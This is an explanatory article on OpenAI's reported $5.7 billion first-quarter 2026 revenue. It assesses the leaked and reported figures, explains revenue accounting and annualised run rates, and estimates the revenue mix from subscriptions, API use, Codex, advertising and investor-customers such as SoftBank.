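# OpenAI's $5.7 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026

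## What was reported, and how firm the figure is

OpenAI is the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 21 May 2026, The Information, a subscription technology news site, reported that OpenAI had about $5.7 billion in revenue from January to March. The reporter, Sri Muppidi, cited two people with knowledge of the company's finances. The figure was nearly $1 billion more than the first-quarter revenue of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival and the maker of the Claude models.

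Without a subscription, readers can see little beyond the headline of The Information's article, *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter*, so most people learned the figure from other outlets. One of the fuller accounts is *OpenAI’s Codex Helps Drive Nearly $6 Billion Quarter*, from PYMNTS, a trade news site on payments. According to PYMNTS, The Information credited the quarter to OpenAI's coding tool Codex, sales to businesses and early tests of advertising, and considered the company still on pace for its goal of $30 billion in revenue for the year. The "nearly $6 billion" in the headlines is $5.7 billion rounded up.

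### What OpenAI sells, and what counts as revenue

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and released ChatGPT in late 2022. Most people use ChatGPT for free. Some pay a monthly subscription for heavier use and better models, and companies buy versions of it for their staff. Software developers pay for the API, which lets their programs send requests to OpenAI's models and get answers back. Their bill depends mostly on how much text they send and receive. Codex is an agent for writing software. A user describes a change, and Codex edits the code, runs it and tries to fix what fails.

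All of these products need two kinds of computing, training and inference. Training builds a model by using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust its internal numbers until its predictions are good. OpenAI pays for this before the model brings in any revenue. Inference runs the finished model to answer each request, so its cost rises with use, including use by people who pay nothing.

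Revenue is what a company earns from its customers in a period, before subtracting costs. Under GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles, the standard US accounting rules), a company records revenue when it delivers the service, regardless of when the customer pays. If a customer pays $240 on 1 March for a year of ChatGPT, OpenAI has delivered one month of service by the end of the quarter, so $20 counts as first-quarter revenue. The other $220 stays on the balance sheet as a liability, because OpenAI still owes the customer 11 months of service. Money from investors never counts as revenue, so first-quarter revenue excludes the $122 billion funding round that OpenAI closed on the last day of the quarter.

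The $5.7 billion is probably a GAAP figure. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Associated Press in April that the company already measured its revenue the way a listed firm would have to report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Fortune (2026) quoted the interview in June. The doubt comes from another number in the May report, a profit margin that left out some large costs such as staff pay in shares. Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter by the journalist Ed Zitron, noted that this margin presumably did not follow GAAP. That is a fair point about the margin, but leaving out costs does not change the revenue figure.

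OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so it does not have to file public quarterly accounts with the SEC as companies listed in the US do. It shares its results with investors and lenders on terms agreed with them, and the public learns the figures only if the company or someone else who has seen them discloses them.

### The evidence for $5.7 billion

The only evidence on the record is OpenAI's statement, when it announced the funding round on 31 March, that it was "now generating $2B in revenue per month" (OpenAI, 2026). That fits a quarter a little under $6 billion if revenue was rising. OpenAI had some legal reason to be accurate, because it was making the claim to investors and US securities fraud law applies to private companies too. Still, the figure is a round number for one month, taken from a promotional announcement. It makes quarterly revenue between $5 billion and $6 billion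 believable, but it is too imprecise to distinguish $5.7 billion from $5.5 billion.

The best evidence for the figure to one decimal place is a set of documents that OpenAI gave its shareholders. The Information described them on 16 June, and the news agency Reuters relayed the story the same day. Dey (2026), in *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports*, gave the quarter's revenue as $5.7 billion and added that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. News agencies routinely include that caveat when they relay another outlet's exclusive. It means that Reuters had not confirmed the story itself at the time of writing, and is no reason to think the story wrong.

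The shareholder documents are better evidence than conversations, because a person can misremember or pass on a preliminary number. They also included other financial figures alongside revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* lists the gross margin, which shows the cost of serving customers as a share of sales, as well as the operating loss, stock pay, and cash in hand. Someone inventing or garbling the revenue figure would have to make all of these consistent with it.

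The May report is weaker on its own. Nobody outside The Information can judge who the two sources were or what they wanted. The timing is somewhat suspicious. The day before, The Information had reported that OpenAI was preparing to file for an initial public offering (IPO, a first sale of shares to the public) and that Anthropic expected its first operating profit, so an OpenAI insider might well have wanted a large number in the news that week. But the May report also gave an adjusted loss of $1.22 for every dollar of revenue, which someone trying to flatter the company would be unlikely to leak.

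The May and June reports also agree on the size of the loss relative to revenue, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The June documents show an operating loss of $9.3 billion. Excluding about $2.3 billion of stock pay leaves a loss of about $7 billion, or a little over 1.2 times revenue, which matches the ratio reported in May. The two people were very likely reading from the same accounts that shareholders received, or from a close draft of them.

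In August, The Wall Street Journal became the second newsroom to publish the figure, in a report on OpenAI's results for April to June. *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) says the Journal cited people familiar with the company's finances, who put second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, up from $5.7 billion in the first quarter. A Chinese summary of the Journal's report, *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (CBINEWS, 2026), also gives the first-quarter operating loss, again $9.3 billion.

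Even the comparison in Muppidi's report has held up. Anthropic has since disclosed second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, and its IPO filing shows that this was a rise of 144% on the quarter before, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. That puts Anthropic's first quarter at about $4.75 billion, and the gap at just under $1 billion. (The two companies count some sales differently, so the gap means less than it seems to.)

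The reports all rely on the accounts OpenAI presented to investors. Because several journalists reported $5.7 billion, readers can be confident that they recorded the figure correctly and that OpenAI gave investors the same figure in June and August. But neither these reports nor more leaks of the same accounts can confirm that OpenAI calculated its revenue correctly.

### The audited accounts for 2024 and 2025

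A different leak bears on how OpenAI counts revenue. It is easily confused with the shareholder documents because the press reported both in mid-June. Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry's finances, obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for two full years and shared the figures with the Financial Times. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives revenue of $3.7 billion for 2024 and $13.07 billion for 2025.

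Zitron writes that the Financial Times independently verified the documents. According to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), people familiar with the matter confirmed the audited figures to the newspaper, so these accounts also reached the public through unnamed people. Zitron's hostility to OpenAI makes the figures more credible, if anything. He calls the company's condition "deeply concerning" and had no motive to exaggerate its sales, and the 2025 total was good news for OpenAI because it beat the company's own target, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026).

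In an audit, an outside accounting firm tests a company's books against evidence that the company does not fully control. For revenue, the auditors trace a sample of recorded sales to contracts, usage records and bank receipts. They also closely check sales booked around the end of the year, because the simplest way to inflate a period's revenue is to book the next period's sales early. The firm then signs an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all material respects, where "material" means large enough to change a reader's decisions. An audit can miss fraud, and it is not designed to catch every small error. An outside firm has checked the $13.07 billion this way, but nothing in the reporting on the first quarter of 2026 suggests that anyone outside OpenAI has done the same for the $5.7 billion.

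Listed companies do not normally have their quarterly accounts audited either, so the lack of an audit is less serious than it may sound. Their accountants review the quarterly accounts, mostly by questioning management and looking for unusual changes in the numbers, and run full tests only at the end of the year.

The leaked first-quarter figures also lack the notes that come with full annual accounts, which explain when the company counts a sale as revenue, what it has committed to buy, and how much business it does with its shareholders. Zitron reported from the 2025 accounts that SoftBank, a Japanese group that is one of OpenAI's largest investors, paid OpenAI $867 million that year, and that Microsoft, another investor, paid $303 million. If all of that was revenue, about 9% of OpenAI's sales came from these two investors. No comparable detail has come out for the first quarter of 2026.

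OpenAI's audited accounts end on 31 December 2025, just before the quarter began, but they allow a rough check of the $5.7 billion figure. The Decoder reports that first-quarter revenue was about three times its level a year earlier, which implies about $1.9 billion for the first quarter of 2025. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes a nearly threefold rise in third-quarter revenue from the year before, so the third quarter of 2025 came to perhaps $3.4 billion. Subtracting both from the audited 2025 total of $13.07 billion leaves about $7.8 billion for the second and fourth quarters together. If second-quarter revenue was midway between the first and third quarters, at around $2.65 billion, fourth-quarter revenue was a little over $5 billion.

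An increase from there to $5.7 billion is unremarkable. The estimate is too loose to reveal an error of a few hundred million dollars, because both multiples are rounded and the second quarter is a guess, but it would have revealed a large one. If the reported figure had been $8 billion, for example, OpenAI's revenue would have had to grow by more than half in the three months after the audited period ended.

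### Whether OpenAI has confirmed it

OpenAI has not published its results for the quarter. In June it sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement, the document a company must file before it can sell shares to the public. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Starts IPO Process With Confidential SEC Filing* (2026) reported that the company had not set a date or disclosed terms. Filing confidentially lets SEC staff review the accounts and ask for changes without making them public. Anthropic is further along in the same process. Its registration statement became public in October and, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026), disclosed the company's finances in full for the first time.

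OpenAI will go public later than investors expected. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Fortune that the company would not list in 2026. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) describes this as the first on-the-record confirmation. At the start of December, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company now planned to list in the first half of 2027. Until it lists, OpenAI is briefing investors privately. It gave them its third-quarter results on a call on 10 November and declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about them.

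There is also no sign that OpenAI later restated, or corrected, its first-quarter results. The Journal reported that second-quarter revenue grew 18% to $6.7 billion, which implies $5.7 billion for the first quarter. Dina was still citing the second-quarter figure in November, after the Journal had seen third-quarter documents. This is mild evidence, because Dina was repeating the August report and a small revision could have gone to shareholders without any journalist hearing of it.

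US rules require a company to publish its registration statement at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors, so OpenAI's audited annual accounts should be public by then. The first-quarter figure may appear slightly later. A listed company must report each quarter alongside the same quarter of the previous year, so if OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, its accounts for January to March 2027 will have to include its own figure for January to March 2026.

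## Quarterly revenue and annualised revenue

Quarterly revenue is what a company earned from its customers in three calendar months. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is what it earned in some shorter recent period, multiplied up to the length of a year. For a company growing as fast as OpenAI, the two can seem to describe different businesses. OpenAI earned $5.7 billion from January to March 2026, yet The Information reported that its annualised revenue had already topped $25 billion by the end of February. In the twelve months to the end of March, OpenAI actually earned about $17 billion. (That is the audited $13.07 billion for 2025, minus the first quarter of 2025 and plus the first quarter of 2026.)

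### How a sale becomes revenue

OpenAI earns API revenue as developers use its models, but it spreads the revenue from a yearly subscription over twelve months. A rise in API use therefore increases revenue sooner than a rise in yearly plan sales. A $240 yearly ChatGPT plan bought in March adds only $20 of revenue a month. If a developer buys $1,000 of API credit in advance and uses $900 of it by 31 March, OpenAI has earned $900 and still owes $100 of service. Anthropic also charges for much of its service by use, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) notes that customers' activity will affect when it records revenue.

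GAAP has rules for all of this, but none for annualised revenue, so each company chooses its own period and multiplier. The investment platform Augment, which holds Anthropic shares, notes in *Anthropic's S-1* that companies usually annualise recent revenue but sometimes annualise recent bookings, the value of signed orders. For the yearly subscriber, annualising March revenue gives $20 times 12, or $240, which is what the customer pays, while annualising the March booking gives $240 times 12, or $2,880.

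OpenAI calculates annualised revenue by multiplying its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13, according to a person with direct knowledge of its finances whom The Information cited in March. Four weeks are a better base than a calendar month because months vary in length. A company that earns exactly $1 million every day would report $336 million if it multiplied February's revenue by 12 and $372 million if it multiplied March's by 12, an 11% rise even though its daily revenue hadn't changed. Multiplying any four weeks' revenue by 13 would give $364 million.

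Anthropic calculates annualised revenue in nearly the same way as OpenAI. It multiplies the last 28 days of usage sales by 13 and its monthly subscription income by 12, then adds the two, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* treats the methods as similar, and the difference in arithmetic is too small to matter.

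### Fitting $5.7 billion to $2 billion a month and $25 billion a year

OpenAI's first-quarter revenue of $5.7 billion averages $1.9 billion a month, or $22.8 billion annualised. On 31 March, OpenAI said it was "now generating" $2 billion a month. The two figures are consistent, because a growing business earns more in the last month of a quarter than in the average month. For example, monthly revenue of $1.8 billion, $1.9 billion and $2 billion would add up to $5.7 billion.

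Faster growth within the quarter would stretch the range further. Suppose an invented company earns $1.7 billion in January, $1.9 billion in February and $2.1 billion in March. Its quarterly revenue is also $5.7 billion, but its annualised revenue depends on the period it picks:

| Period | Calculation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January | $1.7bn × 12 | $20.4bn |
| Whole quarter | $5.7bn × 4 | $22.8bn |
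| Last four weeks of March | $1.9bn × 13 | $24.7bn |
| March | $2.1bn × 12 | $25.2bn |
| Last week of March, if it brought in $500 million | $0.5bn × 52 | $26bn |

None of these figures is false, and the highest is over $5 billion more than the lowest.

Growth during the quarter cannot by itself reconcile OpenAI's $25 billion in annualised revenue with the $5.7 billion in quarterly revenue it reported to shareholders. It could if the $25 billion described late March, but The Information dated the figure to the end of February. February is the middle month of the quarter, when a steadily growing business earns roughly its monthly average for the quarter. The $25 billion implies revenue of $1.92 billion in four weeks. The Information put the annualised figure for the end of December at $21.4 billion. If January's pace was halfway between the two figures and March only matched February's pace,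 revenue for the quarter should have been about $6 billion. If revenue kept growing in March, the total should have been nearly $6.2 billion.

One very good week might explain why the annualised figure is higher than the quarter's total implies. GMT8 Press' *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap* (2026), a short summary of The Information's story, says that OpenAI's peak week would have given an annualised figure of around $30 billion. That week would have brought in about $580 million, leaving an average of about $450 million for the other three weeks in the four-week period. Annualised, those three weeks come to a little over $23 billion, close to what the quarter's total implies. GMT8 Press is a weak source, and it gives OpenAI's multiplier as 12, whereas The Information gives 13. A spike would also help explain why The Information reported that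 annualised revenue had nearly quadrupled in a year when quarterly revenue had only tripled. Alternatively, OpenAI may calculate the four-week figure from preliminary sales data that differ from its final accounts, which no public information rules out.

Similarly, in the next quarter, The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* put OpenAI's annualised revenue at roughly $30 billion in May, but four times its April to June revenue was only $26.8 billion. The May figure is separate from OpenAI's $30 billion target for calendar 2026. Run rates tend to reach the press when they set a record or pass a round number, so the published figures are more likely to reflect good weeks.

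Annualised figures are not always high compared with quarterly revenue. Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* appeared in August, halfway through a quarter in which OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion at an annual rate.

### Quarter by quarter since 2024

OpenAI's audited revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. The Information reported, based on disclosures to shareholders, that revenue in the first half of 2025 was about $4.3 billion, 16% more than in all of 2024. The press has reported revenue for three quarters of 2026, at $5.7 billion, $6.7 billion and $10 billion.

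The individual quarters of 2025 are not public. First-quarter revenue was about $1.9 billion, so the half-year total puts the second quarter at about $2.4 billion. This figure replaces the guess used in the rough check against the audited accounts. If the third quarter brought in $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion, that leaves $5.2 billion to $5.4 billion for the fourth.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Basis |
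|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | about $1.9bn | not known | derived |
| Q2 2025 | about $2.4bn | about 26% | derived |
| Q3 2025 | about $3.5bn | about 46% | derived |
| Q4 2025 | about $5.3bn | about 51% | derived |
| Q1 2026 | $5.7bn | about 8% | reported; growth derived |
| Q2 2026 | $6.7bn | 18% | reported |
| Q3 2026 | $10bn | almost 50% | reported |

Two public statements from 2025 support the middle of the table. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI put its annualised revenue at $10 billion in June, close to the $9.6 billion given by multiplying the derived second-quarter revenue by four. SaaStr, a site about the software business, reported that July was OpenAI's first month with $1 billion in revenue, which is plausible for the first month of a $3.5 billion quarter.

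The fourth-quarter estimate is the least certain, because errors in the other estimates carry over into it. Revenue of $5.3 billion would mean an average pace of about $21 billion a year, almost as high as the $21.4 billion reported for the end of December. In a fast-growing quarter, the average should be well below the closing pace. Christmas may have held the December figure down, since offices use less software over the holidays. If it didn't, fourth-quarter revenue was probably nearer $5 billion, which would put growth in the first quarter of 2026 closer to 14% than to 8%.

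OpenAI's quarterly revenue tripled from $1.9 billion to $5.7 billion in a year, but roughly nine-tenths of that rise had happened by the end of December, so the company was growing much more slowly at the start of 2026 than the tripling suggests. TechSpot described monthly revenue as approaching $2 billion at the end of 2025, and OpenAI announced $2 billion three months later. The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports* described the company as "growing faster than almost any business in history", which is fair for the year as a whole.

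A company has to grow by about 32% every quarter to triple its revenue in a year. At 8% a quarter, revenue rises by only 36% in a year. At 18% it nearly doubles, and at the third quarter's rate it would grow almost fivefold. The comparison with a year earlier hardly changed despite the slowdown and recovery in quarterly growth. Revenue was 3 times its year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026, about 2.8 times in the second and nearly 3 times in the third.

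According to Wheatley, OpenAI told investors in August that growth had sped up since it released new models in July, but gave no numbers. The third-quarter result supported this claim. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* described a rebound "from a period of slower growth" and credited demand for the newer models and for business products. The Straits Times also credited aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents.

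### Annualised revenue against whole years

It is easy to mistake an annualised figure for a year's revenue. In January, OpenAI's finance chief gave year-end annualised figures of $2 billion for 2023, $6 billion for 2024 and more than $20 billion for 2025 (Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Audited revenue was $3.7 billion for 2024 and $13.07 billion for 2025. Knobloch's *OpenAI Triples Computing Power and Revenue*, published on the German technology site heise, reported that OpenAI's annual revenue had passed $20 billion, about 50% more than the audited figure for 2025. The mistake is understandable, because Friar introduced the figures as "revenue" and marked them as annualised only with the abbreviation ARR.

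Even OpenAI's own statements disagree. When it announced its funding round in March, OpenAI said its revenue at the end of 2024 was $1 billion a quarter, or $4 billion a year, while Friar gave a figure of $6 billion a year. Friar's figure is probably more accurate, because revenue of only $1 billion in the last quarter of 2024 would have had to almost double in the next three months to reach the derived $1.9 billion.

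Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, complained in April that OpenAI and Anthropic kept updating the public with monthly or annualised revenue, which is "not exactly what investors need to know". He wanted the companies to list their shares and publish proper accounts. That would be better, but annualised revenue is more up to date than anything in the accounts, and for a growing company it is a cautious guide to the year ahead. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion at the end of 2024, and the company earned $13.07 billion in 2025. Its annualised revenue was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, and it earned $22.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion for September and an expected $70 billion by the end of the year. These figures will also prove cautious if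 growth continues, but too high if customers leave or prices fall.

### One-off jobs, promotions and pilots

Suppose a law firm pays $1 million in March to have a model summarise its old case files, and then stops. Quarterly revenue correctly rises by $1 million, but annualised revenue rises by $13 million, $12 million of which the firm will never pay.

The firm can stop because pay-as-you-go customers have no obligation to continue. Kahn (2026) made this point about Anthropic in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic has committed to billions of dollars in computing costs, while its customers "can walk away at any time". OpenAI's API customers are probably in a similar position.

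The objection to this example is that OpenAI has many customers, and as one finishes a job another starts, so changes in revenue from one-off work largely cancel out in the total. Friar also describes API spending as tied to "production workloads", meaning software that customers run as part of their daily business, and a company that has built its help desk on OpenAI's models will not switch it off without good reason. But it can send the same requests to a cheaper model, and a rival's price cut or better product is available to every customer in the same week, so the resulting losses do not cancel out. Wheatley reported in August that many organisations had already moved to cheaper open-source models.

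Promotions distort the figure more directly. If developers normally spend $100 million on a coding tool in four weeks, its annualised revenue is $1.3 billion. If the company then offers 30% off for four weeks and developers do twice as much work with the tool, they spend $140 million, and annualised revenue rises to $1.82 billion. But if they only brought forward work planned for the next month, revenue will be unusually low in the following four weeks, and the company is unlikely to publicise the annualised figure for that period.

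A permanent price cut does not reverse in this way, but it makes earlier annualised figures out of date because they rest on the old prices. Benzinga, citing an index from the data firm Silicon Data, reported in August that prices for leading American models had fallen by almost a quarter since mid-July. After a cut of a quarter, customers have to use a third more to keep revenue level. Use of OpenAI's models seems to have grown by well over that amount, as its president, Greg Brockman, said that annualised revenue rose by more than 20% in July alone.

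OpenAI's advertising pilot is the weakest case for annualising revenue. OpenAI announced in March that the pilot had reached more than $100 million in ARR in under six weeks. That is about $1.9 million a week. Even if advertisers had spent at that rate from the first day, six weeks would have brought in under $12 million, or 0.2% of the quarter's revenue. Advertisers often try a new outlet with a small test budget before deciding whether to return, so six weeks of spending is poor evidence of what they will spend in a year.

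### Why "recurring" is a stricter word

ARR usually stands for annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given day. The measure comes from companies that sell software on long contracts. A three-year contract worth $1.2 million counts as $400,000. ARR excludes one-off fees and any usage beyond what the customer has committed to buy. GAAP does not define this measure either, but the word "recurring" implies that the customer has agreed to keep paying, or at least has a record of renewing. If customers renew 95% of their contracts by value, $100 million of recurring revenue will bring in about $95 million the next year before any new sales.

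Most of OpenAI's figures do not meet that standard. The $10 billion figure from June 2025 included API sales as well as subscriptions, according to Fortune. SaaStr multiplied OpenAI's first $1 billion month by 12 and called the result $12 billion of ARR. Yearly plans and long contracts with companies would qualify. Monthly ChatGPT subscriptions are borderline because subscribers can cancel at the end of any month, though many stay for years. Pay-as-you-go API use and test advertising would not qualify.

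To work out how much of OpenAI's revenue recurs, an outsider would need to know how much of it comes from long contracts and how many subscribers cancel each month. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst listed similar information to look for at Anthropic, including how much usage customers have committed to by contract and whether they consistently spend more over time. Anthropic discloses part of this in its filing, which reports remaining performance obligations, the revenue it has yet to earn from existing customer agreements. OpenAI has not published an equivalent figure.

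## Where the money came from

OpenAI divides its revenue into consumer revenue, mostly from ChatGPT subscriptions, and enterprise revenue, from businesses and developers. On 31 March, OpenAI said that enterprise made up more than 40% of revenue and was on track to match consumer revenue by the end of 2026. The company's revenue chief repeated both claims a week later in *The next phase of enterprise AI* (Dresser, 2026). A 40% share of the quarter's $5.7 billion is about $2.3 billion, which would leave about $3.4 billion from consumers.

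The "more than 40%" figure for enterprise revenue is a minimum, but the true share was probably not much higher, since OpenAI had good reason to say "nearly half" if it could. In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, described the split at the start of the year as about 60% consumer and 40% enterprise, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. Enterprise revenue would be about $2.3 billion at 40% and $2.6 billion at 45%, a difference of about $300 million. At 45%, consumer revenue would be $3.1 billion. OpenAI has also not said how it sorts customers. It presumably counts a freelance designer who pays for ChatGPT as a consumer and a two-person startup on the API as an enterprise, though their bills may be similar.

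### What consumers paid

An average of about 905 million people used ChatGPT each week in the quarter. It had 55 million paying customers at the end of March, up from about 47 million in December, so about 6% of users paid.

If the number of paying customers rose steadily over the quarter, it averaged 51 million. Consumer revenue of $3.1 billion to $3.4 billion would then be roughly $20 to $22 per paying customer per month.

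The standard plan, ChatGPT Plus, costs $20 a month in the US, and the top plan during the quarter, Pro, cost $200. Go, a cheaper plan with advertising, costs $5 or $8 depending on the country. An average of $20 to $22 is a little high, because Go subscribers pull it down. If a quarter of subscribers were on Go at an average of $7, then 2% to 3% of all subscribers, or 1 million to 1.6 million people, would have to be on Pro to bring the average back up. That number is high but plausible, given how quickly programmers were taking up Codex.

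The estimate assumes that the 55 million excludes people whose employers pay for their ChatGPT accounts. PYMNTS calls them "paying consumer subscribers", which supports this, but other reports call them paying customers. *OpenAI Revenue, Valuation, and Funding in 2026*, a secondhand source, puts paying business users at more than 9 million early in the year. If the 55 million included them, only about 42 million consumers would have been paying on average, and each would have spent $25 to $27 a month. That would require roughly twice as many Pro subscribers, so the 55 million probably excludes business users.

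Zitron suspects in *OpenAI Had A Negative 122% Non-GAAP Operating Margin In Q1 2026* that cheap Go subscriptions explain much of the increase in the share of users who pay. He notes that OpenAI gave users in India a free year of Go in late 2025, but he cannot confirm whether the total of paying users includes them. Go probably brought in many of the new payers. But if a large part of the 55 million paid $5 or nothing, the average payment would be well below $20, unless far more people were on Pro than seems likely.

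The 8 million extra paying subscribers also added less to the quarter's revenue than you might expect. Assuming they joined at a steady rate, they added about $240 million if they all chose Plus, or about $100 million if they all chose Go at the US price.

### The missed billion

OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to reach 1 billion weekly users in 2025. It reached about 920 million in February 2026, and the quarter's average was lower. Zitron concludes that growth had stalled. He adds that most companies report monthly users rather than weekly ones, and that the share of users who pay would be smaller if calculated from a monthly count.

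He was right about the quarter. If February averaged 920 million users, January and March must have averaged just under 900 million. If 920 million was only the best week, the audience could have been growing, but only slightly, because OpenAI was still saying "more than 900 million" on 31 March. Consumer revenue therefore grew in early 2026 mainly because OpenAI persuaded existing users to pay.

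The stall did not last. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Friar put weekly users at 1.2 billion in November. A missed user target is a poor guide to revenue anyway, because 94% of users pay nothing and cost money to serve. OpenAI seems to have come to the same view. *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in December that the company wanted employees to concentrate on short-term revenue instead of expanding the user base.

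### Seats and API usage

Companies buy ChatGPT by the seat, meaning an account for one employee. For smaller firms the list price was $25 to $30 a month during the quarter, and large firms negotiate their own. A firm with 200 seats at $25 pays $5,000 a month even if half the staff never log in. If there were 9 million business users and each brought in $25 a month, seats earned OpenAI about $675 million in the quarter. That is a guess built on a weak source, and discounts for large customers would lower it. It does suggest that most of the $2.3 billion to $2.6 billion in enterprise revenue came from elsewhere, chiefly the API. (OpenAI's share of sales made through Microsoft may also be in there.)

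OpenAI charges for the API by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Each model has one price per million tokens for the text a developer sends and a higher price for the text the model generates. At the end of March the API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, a rate that would come to nearly 2 quadrillion over a 90-day quarter.

Token counts are poor evidence of revenue, though. At that volume, each 10-cent increase in the average price per million tokens adds about $190 million in quarterly revenue. The average price could not have been much above $1.30 per million, because enterprise revenue would then have exceeded $2.6 billion even with no revenue from seats. That limit would be somewhat higher if volume was lower earlier in the quarter. Customers can also double their token use and still pay less by moving simple jobs to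 a small, cheap model.

### Codex

Revenue from Codex is spread across consumer subscriptions, company seats and API bills because Codex has no single price. Paid ChatGPT plans include it up to a limit, and users who reach the limit can buy more or upgrade to a more expensive plan. Developers who connect it through the API pay by the token. In February OpenAI also opened Codex to free users for a limited time. A programmer who upgrades from Plus to Pro for more Codex adds $180 a month to revenue that OpenAI probably counts as consumer, but an existing Plus subscriber who starts using Codex within the plan's limit adds no revenue.

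OpenAI said on 31 March that Codex had over 2 million weekly users, five times as many as three months earlier, and that usage was growing by more than 70% a month. These rates are consistent, since growing 70% a month for three months multiplies usage by about five. Eight days later, Dresser wrote that Codex had "just hit" 3 million. At 70% a month, 2 million users would have become only about 2.3 million in that time, so either growth jumped or the March figure was out of date.

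OpenAI has not published Codex's revenue. The closest figure is an estimate by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* puts Codex at $1 billion annualised in January 2026, or about $83 million a month. It puts Anthropic's rival tool Claude Code at $2.5 billion annualised in February and the independent coding tool Cursor at $2 billion. If Codex's revenue stayed at its January level, it brought in $250 million in the quarter, or 4% of OpenAI's total. If revenue grew by 70% a month along with usage, it brought in about $470 million, or 8%.

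Sacra's estimate of $83 million a month looks high for January. OpenAI's growth figures imply that weekly users rose from about 400,000 to under 700,000 during the month, so the estimate would require more than $120 from each of them. Programmers on the $200 plan and companies with large API bills do pay that much, but most users probably didn't. The estimate may count Codex users' whole subscriptions, including what they would have paid for ChatGPT anyway.

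Still, The Information's claim that Codex helped drive the quarter is believable. Total revenue rose by only about $400 million to $700 million from the previous quarter. If Codex's revenue started at even half of Sacra's figure and grew with usage, it would have exceeded $200 million in the first quarter, and most of that would probably be new.

### Advertising

The same report also credited advertising tests, but these could have added little. A full quarter at the pilot's annualised rate of $100 million would have brought in only $25 million, or 0.4% of revenue, and the pilot was too new to have run at that rate for the whole quarter.

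Advertising mattered more as a possible source of future revenue than as a current one. It is the only one of OpenAI's businesses that earns money from people who will never subscribe. Sam Altman, the chief executive, once called it a "last resort", according to The Stack's *OpenAI*, but the company has since expanded it quickly. Advertising revenue reached an annualised $1 billion in August, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of reports in the Journal and The Information. That is $250 million a quarter, or 2.5% of third-quarter revenue.

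By December Friar was putting ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue at $3 billion, but EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that this followed a spike on Cyber Monday. Before the holidays the figure was $2 billion. That is less than $2 a year for each of the roughly 1.1 billion people who do not pay, while a Plus subscriber pays $240 a year.

### A customer that is also an owner

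Some of OpenAI's revenue comes from its own investors. Zitron found that SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025, which was 6.6% of OpenAI's sales if all of it was revenue. The amount SoftBank paid in the first quarter of 2026 is not public. It would have been about $217 million, or nearly 4% of the $5.7 billion, if SoftBank kept paying at the 2025 rate, and about $375 million if its share of OpenAI's sales stayed the same.

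SoftBank invested $7.5 billion in OpenAI in April 2025 and another $22.5 billion in December, which took its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. SoftBank also co-led the funding round that closed on 31 March.

The worry is that an investor can raise the value of its own stake by also buying the company's products, since higher sales help to justify a higher valuation. The March round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about 50 times its revenue over the previous twelve months. If investors applied the same multiple to any extra revenue, each additional dollar would add about $50 to OpenAI's value and about $5.50 to the value of an 11% stake. SoftBank would then come out ahead on paper even if it never used what it bought. An analyst quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Helps Drive up Profits for Japanese Backer SoftBank* warned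 more generally that SoftBank's concentrated bet creates a "self-reinforcing valuation loop".

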